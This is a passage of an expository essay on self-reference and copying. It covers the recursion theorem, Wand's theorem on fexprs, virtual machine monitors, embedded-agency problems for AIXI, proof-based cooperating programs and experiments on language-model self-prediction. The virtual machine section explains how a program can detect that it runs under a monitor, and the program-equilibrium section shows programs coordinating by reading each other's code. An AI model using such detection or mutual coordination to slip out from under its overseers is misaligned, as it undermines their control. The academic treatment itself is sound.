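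The theorem guarantees that some program behaves the same as its transformation by *f*, but not that the two have the same text. If *f* adds 1 to every program's number, the two programs are always different, since no number equals its successor. But in any standard numbering, some program behaves exactly like the next one on the list.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) concludes that every procedure in its small example language might as well use its own source code. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) likewise takes the theorem to show that programs can refer to their own texts. Such a program could measure its text, search it for errors or even choose an action by reasoning about it.

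The theorem guarantees that there is always a program that answers as the original would, except that it prints its own text when asked. Engineers could therefore build a device that is honest about its own text, even though they seem to need the finished text before they can finish writing it. If the original would have printed the original's text, the honest device is not an exact copy.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) contrasts this use of a program's own text with ordinary recursion, in which a program only calls itself. For example, to find the product of the numbers from 1 to 5, a program can call itself to get the product from 1 to 4, then multiply by 5. Calling any equivalent program would work equally well, because the program needs only the answer, 24. A program that reads itself gets a full copy of its own source code, and the different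 code of an equivalent program would not be a substitute.

### Wand's theorem

Equivalence changes far more drastically when larger programs can read the text of their parts than when each program deals only with its own text.

Computer scientists usually call two pieces of code contextually equivalent if replacing one with the other inside any larger program never makes an observable difference. *Interaction Equivalence* (2024) describes this as a black-box principle. Contextual equivalence resembles behavioural equivalence, with larger programs in place of input histories. Compilers depend on it whenever they replace slow code with faster code.

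Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that this relation becomes trivial in a simple language whose programs can inspect unevaluated code. He started from the lambda-calculus, a small language in which everything is a function. An expression is either a variable, a function or the application of one expression to another. The function λ*x*.*x* returns its input. λ*y*.*y* is the same function, because the variable's name makes no difference.

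Normally, the calculus has no way to read code. Kavvos gives a short proof by the logician Henk Barendregt, which uses the function λ*x*.*x*, called I. Applying I to itself gives I, so the calculus treats II and I as equal. A function that returned the text of its argument would have to return equal results for both, but their texts are different, so no such function can exist.

Wand therefore added two constructs. One, called a fexpr, lets a function receive the text of its argument, in coded form, before anything evaluates it. The other, eval, turns coded text back into a running program. His theorem states that in this language

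*M* ≅ *N* if and only if *M* ≡α *N*,

where ≅ means contextual equivalence and ≡α means that the two texts are the same apart from the names of bound variables, such as the *x* in λ*x*.*x*.

Suppose a program reads its argument's text, stops if it finds an application and otherwise runs forever. It stops on II and runs forever on I, though an ordinary program could not tell these two arguments apart. Whenever two texts differ in more than their variable names, a program can check the place where they differ and stop for only one of them. Texts that differ only in those names have the same code, so no program can separate them.

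In Wand's language, the agent's rule "subtract one unless the count is 0" would not be interchangeable with a list of four separate entries, although both always give the same count, because a larger program could read either one and act on how it is written.

A system could also read its own code. Suppose the student's copy had one module that did arithmetic and another that read the first module's program and reported how it worked. If engineers replaced the arithmetic module with a different one that gave the same answers, the copy's sums would stay the same, but its account of how it did them might change. The argument for replacing a brain neuron by neuron doesn't face this problem, because neurons respond to one another's signals without inspecting how those signals are produced. Replacing a part with a behavioural equivalent is sure to preserve the system's behaviour only if the other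 parts depend on nothing but that part's outputs.

Lee (2026), in *Guarded Realization Semantics*, proves a more general conflict between three conditions:

- Some different programs count as equal, and programs that count as equal always give the same observable results.
- We can substitute equals for equals everywhere, including inside quoted code and the tests that inspect it.
- Some test of quoted code gives a different result for every different program.

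The proof starts with two different programs that count as equal. By the second condition, their quotations are equal, and so are the results of inspecting those quotations, but by the third condition the results are different, which is a contradiction. Lee concludes that a language with both equality of behaviour and inspectable code must be restricted in some way, for example by treating code and behaviour as different sorts of thing or by forbidding some substitutions.

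### Shutt's reply

John Shutt designed Kernel, a programming language in which fexprs are central, so Wand's result seemed to threaten his work. He accepted the proof but thought people drew too broad a conclusion from it. Shutt (2015), the script of a talk he gave in 2007, traces the collapse to the way Wand modelled evaluation.

In Wand's model, an expression is evaluated by default unless its context prevents it, and simplifying an expression is the same operation as evaluating it. A fexpr therefore has to stop its argument from being simplified, which exposes the argument's exact form. In Shutt's alternative, explicit evaluation, an expression is inert data until an instruction triggers its evaluation.

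Under explicit evaluation, the expression "6 × 7" remains two numbers and a sign, while the instruction "evaluate 6 × 7" becomes 42 in any context. In the blog post *Fexpr* (2011), Shutt points out that a fexpr that receives the number 42 can't determine whether it came from multiplying 6 by 7, from the source code or from some other calculation. Only the instruction is therefore interchangeable with "42".

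His system has plenty of such equivalences. In *Explicit evaluation* (2013), he shows that it contains a standard version of the lambda-calculus, and elsewhere he reports that all the old equations still hold in it. But he also grants that Wand's original answer still holds for source texts, which are interchangeable everywhere only if they are identical. In a comment on the earlier post, he describes the collapse as a matter of degree, since a theory becomes more trivial as more of its expressions can be told apart.

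Shutt's reply refutes the claim that a language with fexprs can have no useful theory of equivalence, but it is less effective when somebody can read the copy's program. A program that receives only the logging copy's answer, "unsure", can't tell whether a counter or a list produced it, so the two devices are interchangeable when run. A program that receives the copy's source code can still tell them apart.

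If a program on the inner route reads its own code by opening a file, we have to decide whether the file is part of the system. If it is, two programs that otherwise behave identically may print different files, so they are not equivalent. If the file is an input, this is the outer route again, and we could give Q the file that P would have read, just as we could give the copy the student's scan.

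### Virtual machines

Engineers routinely build copies of this second kind. A virtual machine is a software duplicate of a computer that runs on a real one. A program called a monitor controls the hardware and lets each program run as if it had a computer to itself. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg specified exactly when this works.

"Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures" (Popek and Goldberg, 1974) requires any program run under a virtual machine monitor to have the same effect as it would on the real machine, with two exceptions. Timing may differ because the monitor sometimes has to intervene, which takes a moment. Resources may also differ because the monitor takes up memory, so a program that asks for all the memory may not get it. The paper handles the memory difference by comparing the virtual machine with a smaller real one.

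More precisely, they described a map *f* that sends each state of the real machine to a different state of the machine with the monitor. If the real machine starts in state *S*₁ and halts in state *S*₂, the virtual machine must start in *f*(*S*₁) and halt in *f*(*S*₂). For example, if the monitor occupies the first *k* places in memory, *f* moves the contents of place *i* to place *i* + *k*. Matching states can look different, as long as each computation leads to the matching result.

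Self-examination is the main obstacle to a perfect copy. One IBM computer had an instruction that revealed a physical address in memory. A program that used it under a monitor could detect that everything was *k* places from where it should have been. Other instructions worked differently in supervisor mode, meant for the operating system, and user mode, meant for ordinary programs. The monitor keeps supervisor mode for itself, so an operating system running under it could detect that it was in user mode.

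Popek and Goldberg called an instruction sensitive if its result depends on such facts or if it tries to change the machine's mode or its share of memory. They called an instruction privileged if the hardware interrupts any program that attempts it in user mode and hands control to the monitor. Their theorem states that engineers can build a monitor for a conventional computer of the time if every sensitive instruction is privileged. The blog post *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* calls this the most important result in computer science to be persistently ignored.

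The condition works because it lets the monitor intervene. When a program tries to look up a physical address, the hardware stops it, and the monitor supplies the result the real machine would have given before letting the program continue. To prove that the monitor can always do this, Popek and Goldberg used a lookup table with an entry for every possible state, though they expected engineers to find something more efficient. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since there are sometimes other ways to hide the difference between the virtual machine and the real one.

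The monitor's reply is false if it is about the physical memory but true if it is about the virtual machine's memory. The word "unsure" raised the same question of what it was about for the agent and its logging copy. Popek and Goldberg also showed that a monitor without timing dependencies can run under a copy of itself. The inner monitor gets the same replies it would get if it controlled the hardware, although it controls only what the outer monitor has given it.

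Because of the exception for timing, a program with access to an independent clock might notice the delays and infer that it is running on a virtual machine. *Interaction Equivalence* considers a related refinement of contextual equivalence, which counts the steps a program takes before it stops. If those steps or delays count as output, the virtual machine is only an approximate copy.

### Keeping the match under inspection

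The surest way to keep a self-examining copy equivalent to the original is to give it the same internal workings. If a copy runs exactly the original's program, it can print the program's text, and the printout will both describe the copy truthfully and match the original's output. How much else must match depends on how much the copy can inspect. If it can read only its program, its hardware can differ, but if it can read everything down to the atoms, it must be a duplicate. The more of itself a system can inspect, the fewer exact behavioural copies it can have that also describe themselves truthfully. A duplicate also has the original's self-monitoring, because it has the whole mechanism.

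Another way is to limit what can be inspected. In the newsgroup post *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, DAY (2012) quotes a 1984 remark by the computer scientist Albert Meyer, who thought that quoting code in Lisp, a family of programming languages, seemed "safe enough" because it happens only when the computer first reads the program. A running program can't pass the quoting operation to a procedure and use it on whatever code it encounters.

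Kavvos proposes a more systematic limit, using a language that gives code and values different types. A program can take apart code it receives, combine it with other code or run it to get a value, but it can't recover the code behind an arbitrary value. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) presents a language of this kind in which programs can still access their own code. Languages that handle code also need some workable notion of equivalence for practical reasons. Murawski and Ong (2026) designed a language for programs that build, store and run code, and stress that an optimised program should keep the meaning of the original.

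A limit on reading text may not be enough. Kavvos describes a way to learn about a procedure by recording the inputs it requests. Suppose two procedures each receive a function *f*. One returns *f*(0), and the other returns *f*(0) + *f*(5) − *f*(5). They always give the same number. But if *f* secretly records each request, the record will show a 5 only for the second procedure. In the same way, the student and her copy might give the same answer after looking up different pages in a textbook. If the choice of pages counts as output, the copy has to choose the same pages she does. If it doesn't, the copy must have no way to learn which pages it looked up, or its later answers may differ from hers.

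The limit must also apply to the original. If the original can read its program and the copy can't, they will respond differently when someone asks them to read their programs. This is no problem for the student's copy, because the student has no inner view of her neurons for the copy to match. Whatever she knows about them came from books and pictures.

The remaining way is to supply the inputs that the original would have received. A monitor does this for a virtual machine, and a hospital could do it for the student's copy by altering its scans to show neurons. The copy would then say that everything looked normal, as she does, even in an identical room. But whoever supplies the inputs has to know a lot about the original's implementation, and more still if the inspection is more detailed.

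The agent described earlier stores its count three times and corrects any number that disagrees with the other two. Suppose we add a request to read out all three numbers. As long as nothing breaks, a copy with one counter can answer "2, 2, 2" by repeating its only number. The copy has enough information to match the original's answer, but it has no repair process, and its answer is a false report of its own memory. Suppose we also add a command that changes one stored number and reads out all three before and after the repair. The original answers "2, 0, 2" and then "2, 2, 2". To match it, the copy has to keep track of what would happen to three counters that it doesn't have. This more demanding inspection forces the copy to carry information about how the original monitors its own memory, even if the copy gets its answers from a table.

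False inputs can be dangerous if the copy relies on them. Suppose one of its chips starts to fail, but the fault hasn't yet affected anything it says. An accurate scan would give the copy a reason to see an engineer. The altered scan shows healthy neurons, so the copy goes home reassured, as the student would. Its builders could have someone else check the chips and replace them in time. The copy would then keep matching the student, but only because other people were monitoring the chips it couldn't see.

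## Agents that reason about their own source code

The student's copy had a failing chip that it couldn't see, and it stayed safe only because other people looked after its hardware. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a similar blind spot by definition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares agents like AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can change the player's brain.

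### An agent outside its own world

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has received so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

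The environments on AIXI's list are all computable, but AIXI isn't, because no ordinary program can carry out its calculation, so none of those environments can contain AIXI. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI could learn that anvils crush computers, but it could not consider that crushing one particular computer would end its own calculation, because its formula assumes the calculation will continue.

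Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and lower its reward as it began to lift an anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that AIXI would still be confident that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories. It would learn to avoid lifting anvils, but its trainers would have to anticipate every other danger.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an accident that the agent can survive. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms radiation flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, expecting to behave properly this time, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them. Wyeth and Hutter devised a "hardened" version that recalculates at every step what it would have chosen so far and treats any difference from its actual behaviour as a fact about the environment. Like the logging copy,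 hardened AIXI reconstructs its own past from a record when it needs to. It can therefore detect its own malfunctions without considering that it is a machine, although it can learn only from those it survives.

One could instead let AIXI treat its own actions as more data to predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) test this idea in a very simple environment, where every action is 0 or 1 and the reward is the same digit. A person would soon see the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. In their proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. In deterministic environments, the failure disappears if the agent rescales its predictions so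 that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Doing the opposite of a forecast

An agent that includes itself in its model of the world has to predict its own actions, and there is a general limit on how well anything can do this. Suppose the student's friends want to tell her whether she is about to order tea or coffee. They can use her perfect copy to find out how she would respond to any forecast, but she has decided to order whichever drink they don't predict. The copy orders coffee when told "tea" and tea when told "coffee". Since she would respond the same way, neither forecast would come true if she heard it.

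Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a forecaster facing someone who defies any forecast she hears must either be wrong or keep the forecast secret. If a student would instead go along with either of two forecasts about what she will drink, her friends could decide her drink by choosing which one to announce.

Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to obtain its own source code. If the program could always use that code to predict its next output, it could then give a different one, which is a contradiction. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about machines that consult it, so those questions need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, answer questions about machines that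 consult them while avoiding the contradiction.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines reflective oracles precisely. In the simplest case, a machine always stops and outputs either α or β. Let *q* be the probability that it outputs α. Given the machine and a fraction *p*, the oracle returns yes if *q* > *p* and no if *q* < *p*. If the two are equal, its answer may be random.

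Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether *q*, its own probability of outputting α, is greater than ½, then outputs β if the oracle says yes and α if it says no. If *q* were greater than ½, the oracle would always say yes and the machine would always output β, so *q* would be 0. If *q* were less than ½, the oracle would always say no and the machine would always output α, so *q* would be 1. So *q* must be exactly ½, which requires the oracle to say yes half the time.

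This solution doesn't let the machine predict its next output. The machine outputs β after each yes and α after each no, so every answer is wrong as a forecast. The machine can learn only that its chance of outputting α is ½.

### Reflective versions of AIXI

If AIXI and the environments on its list can all consult a reflective oracle, the list can include environments that contain AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate at least one such oracle. The approximations eventually settle on the right values, though nobody can tell in advance how long this will take. The main limitation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would improve its own program.

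Kusum (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* how self-reference can help an agent learn. Suppose every second digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the digit before it, while the other digits follow no computable rule. The agent whose reward matched its action failed on this pattern. Kusum compares a reflective predictor ξ with a hypothesis ν, which repeats the previous digit at even positions and uses ξ's forecasts at odd ones. The oracle lets ν use these forecasts, so ν is among ξ's hypotheses.

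The predictor can't do much worse than any hypothesis on its list. If we score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit, ξ's total can exceed ν's by at most (*K* + *C*) ln 2. Here *K* is the length in bits of the program that constructs ν from ξ's forecasts, and *C* is a constant. At odd positions the two scores are the same. At even positions ν is certain and correct, so its score is 0. Therefore

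Σ −ln ξ(correct digit) ≤ (*K* + *C*) ln 2,

where the sum covers all the even positions. An endless sum of such terms can stay below a fixed limit only if the terms shrink towards zero, so ξ becomes ever more confident of the right digit.

Wyeth uses a predictor of this kind in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it plans only one step ahead. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them. But it is also less confident than AIXI in its own future actions. If the goal were to reach another island and both agents were excellent swimmers, AIXI would jump in, because its plan includes swimming. Self-reflective AIXI may predict that it would let itself sink once in the water, and so never jump in and find out whether it would.

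Wyeth leaves open what would happen if this agent read its own source code. The agent would presumably become almost certain of what it would do, and would then have to judge the alternatives by imagining actions it was almost certain it would not take.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can go badly wrong this way. In the five-and-ten problem, it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever it takes. It searches for a long but limited time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise, it takes 10.

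We would expect the search to fail. Instead, given enough time, the agent proves that taking 10 would pay nothing, and it takes 5.

Two facts about logic explain this. First, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If the agent takes 5, it is therefore true that if it takes 10, it gets 0. It is equally true that if it takes 10, it gets a million. Second, there is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Writing □P for "P is provable", it states that

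□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true whenever the system can prove P (□P → P), then it can prove P. It can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P seems to express no more than trust in its own proofs.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds and it takes 5.
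2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take 10.
3. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything the agent has proved is true, so more thought won't reveal a mistake. A program that took 10 without examining anything would earn twice as much. Because the agent receives no inputs, a program that simply takes 5 is a perfect behavioural copy of it, even though that program does no reasoning about itself.

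Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual way to find the probability of an outcome given an action is to divide the probability that both occur by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, this means dividing 0 by 0.

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own beliefs. Suppose an agent believed, for every claim, that if it believes the claim, then the claim is true. An argument like the one above would then lead it to believe everything. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers weaker logics that avoid the problem.

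### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to have the agent search for proofs about what its two actions would yield, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. It takes the 10, because it can easily prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the universe with one that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict, the straightforward proofs get longer while the spurious proof stays almost as short, so the agent may find it first. As in Wand's theorem, an agent that reads code can respond differently to two programs that always do the same thing.

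Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the agent may then judge an action by the failure that would cause it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that the damage would lead to disasters. So it goes left, even if the right-hand path is perfectly good.

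An agent could also try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but an action can have different consequences when it is rare and unexpected than when it is habitual. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, and the agent could profit from it. The agent would then wrongly learn that stealing is profitable, when a policy of stealing would have kept it from getting the job.

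*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a bolder repair, in which the agent must act against any proof it finds of what it will do. Suppose it first looks for such proofs, taking 10 if it finds a proof that it will take 5, and taking 5 if it finds a proof that it will take 10. The spurious argument then fails at the first step, because a proof of P would lead to a proof that the agent takes 5. The agent would therefore take 10 and get 10, making P false.

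If the agent's system proves only truths, this first search can't find a proof of what the agent will do, because the agent would then act to make the conclusion false. The agent takes the ten dollars, but it can't know beforehand that it will. An outsider who assumes that the system proves only truths can work out that the agent will take them. Here the outsider knows something about the agent that the agent itself can't know, which is the reverse of privileged access.

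### Cooperating with a copy

The logic that cost the agent five dollars can help two programs that read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

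In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, there called CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Versions of it appeared in Tennenholtz's paper and in earlier work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

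*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that cooperation between two copies of CliqueBot is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. What the altered copy does depends on how it gets its own text. If it reads its own file, it will cooperate only with programs that have the same comment, so it no longer behaves like the original. If it uses a stored template without the comment, it still compares opponents with the original text. It then responds to every opponent exactly as CliqueBot does, which makes it a perfect behavioural copy.

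| Players | First player's move | Second player's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot and CliqueBot | cooperate | cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| CliqueBot and its copy | defect | cooperate | 3 and 0 |
| The copy and another just like it | defect | defect | 1 and 1 |

CliqueBot cooperates only with a program that will cooperate in return, so no opponent can exploit it. A behavioural copy of CliqueBot responds to every opponent in the same way but lacks this protection, because opponents that read its source code treat it differently from the original, and CliqueBot itself exploits it.

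Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would cooperate with more than exact copies of itself. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The outcome when two FairBots meet is hard to guess, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. Suppose the two have different source code, and let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

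1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, so is each half, and therefore both are true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Here too, proving a statement makes it true, but under FairBot's rule the proof leads to an action that benefits both players. The argument still works if the two programs are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different proof systems. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

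FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a somewhat stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

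With unlimited time, FairBot would treat any two programs alike if they treated it alike, because when a program runs and stops, the record of the run is a proof of what the program does. But such a FairBot might search forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called DupocBot, which considers only proofs up to some length *k*. If *k* is large enough, DupocBot cooperates with itself. The paper's results have been checked with the proof-checking language Lean. The limit on proof length makes how a program is written matter again. DupocBot would defect against a copy written in such a convoluted way that the shortest proof of its cooperation was longer than *k*.

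Programs could simulate each other instead of looking for proofs, but if each simply runs the other, neither ever finishes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions more careful simulation strategies, which their supporters consider more robust than the approach based on Löb's theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs with only partial information about each other, such as what they could learn by asking questions. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. A program whose information came entirely from its opponent's behaviour would have to treat a perfect copy the same way as the original.

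*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can cooperate without reading any code. Like self-reflective AIXI, these agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and they use a reflective oracle to keep their predictions about one another consistent. They give more weight to simpler worlds, and a world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. The agents therefore expect those similar to them to act alike. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its duplicate treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the duplicate will cooperate too.

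Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the reasoning is sound, though, it applies equally to a behavioural copy that works differently inside. An original and a perfect copy that receive the same inputs will make the same choice, so an agent that knew this could cooperate with a copy that CliqueBot would defect against.

### Knowing that the code is one's own

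An agent can have a complete description of itself without realising that it is the one described. *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, begins with a story by the philosopher John Perry. He followed a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor with his trolley, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was making the mess. If somebody had told him that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was spilling sugar, he would have stopped only if he knew that he was the bearded philosopher.

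Anderson and Perlis argue that a thought containing the word "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to act correctly on a fact about itself. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Suppose its repair routine is to find the leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I". But if the routine also tells JP-B4 to drive to the shop when the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4", the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" has the right effect without the word "I".

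Anderson and Perlis propose that a token, such as a name in the robot's memory, is a self-representation if it meets three conditions:

- The robot uses the token to represent something.
- The token represents that robot.
- Whenever the robot intends to do something to whatever the token names, it does it to itself.

The description "the only bearded philosopher in the shop" met the first two conditions for Perry but not the third. If Perry had decided to stop that man, he would have gone looking for him.

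The robot also needs a way to store facts about itself under its own name, "JP-B4". A camera shows many objects, so the robot has to work out which of them is its own body. But a sensor in its elbow measures only that elbow, so the robot can store the readings directly under "JP-B4" without having to work out whose elbow it is. Anderson and Perlis think that self-awareness begins with such fixed connections rather than with a judgement about who one is. They imagine someone who wakes up in a laboratory in a robot's body. She would immediately take that body to be hers, however strongly she believed this to be impossible.

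This kind of self-reference survives copying better than a stored program text does. Suppose engineers install JP-B4's software in a second robot with the same connections. The second robot files readings from its own joints under the name "JP-B4" and uses that name to control its own wheels, so by the three conditions the name refers to the second robot. If it stores "JP-B4 is leaking oil" because of oil on its own elbow, the sentence is true. The program Q, by contrast, prints P's text wherever it runs.

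A lookup table in the same body could also drive to the repair shop whenever its sensors detected a leak. It would need to carry the information that the leak was its own, but it might have no reusable token for itself. It would then fail the first condition, even though it always took the right robot in for repair.

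## Does a model know itself better than a copy trained on its behaviour?

JP-B4 has an inner source of information about itself, the sensor in its elbow. A language model might have one too, or it might have only the information anyone could get by reading its answers. Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people could explain their responses better than an observer who knew only the general situation. Researchers can compare a language model with a better-informed observer by training a second model on thousands of the first one's responses. The second model is a rough attempt at a behavioural copy. If the first model still predicts its own responses better than the second does, it seems to have privileged access.

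### Predicting one's own answers

The current work started with *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The team asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical requests. One question asked for the second character of the model's response if it were told to complete "Near the summits of Mount". Others asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The team then made the actual request in a separate conversation and checked the prediction.

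Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The team therefore fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on chosen examples. They used 30,000 correct predictions about the model, drawn from six sets of questions, and then tested it on six other sets. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The team also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples about the target model.

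| Target model | Target predicts itself | Trained rival predicts the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training examples didn't help much either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. However, the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

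The trained models' predictions also partly reflected how likely their answers were. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. In a test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, even though the training examples gave only the most likely answer. Training on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

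In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

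The models could not predict features of their longer responses. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked how long their response would be, what they would call the main character in a story, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also did not always predict their own behaviour better than another model did. Llama learned to predict whether it would give in to pressure, such as a hint or the question "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5%.

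### Running the answer in advance

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. Given the question about "Near the summits of Mount", the network's earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would if someone had asked for the next word. Later layers could then pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain the models' trouble with stories and reviews, since a model can't run through a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer. The team did not look inside the networks to test this explanation.

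Self-simulation requires no separate monitor. The model uses the machinery that normally produces its answers, then works out a property of the result. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because its own machinery might produce a different answer, such as "Everest". A model that simulates itself uses itself much as the student's friends used her perfect copy to find out what she would order. Like the logging copy, the model works out a fact about itself only when someone asks.

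*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction in several newer models without fine-tuning them for it. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of its coming response. In another, it wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh instance of the same model tried to guess the word. Across the tasks, a model did better with its own behaviour than other models did, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). This is evidence of privileged access. But the other models had not been trained on that model's behaviour, so they were much easier to beat than those in Binder and colleagues' study.

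Naphade and colleagues also gave models ethical dilemmas and asked them to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its snap decisions were. The team takes this as evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking for a prediction makes the model weigh the dilemma more carefully. The team's analysis of the internals of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. The model spread its attention more widely over the text when asked to predict, and imposing that pattern on its snap decisions accounted for 23.9% of the difference at the layer they studied. The team conjectures that wider attention helps the model analyse the dilemma more broadly. Such an analysis need not include any information about the model itself.

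### Comparing close relatives

A model resembles itself more than any other model does, and that similarity alone could help it predict itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with close relatives. Some of their 21 models had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

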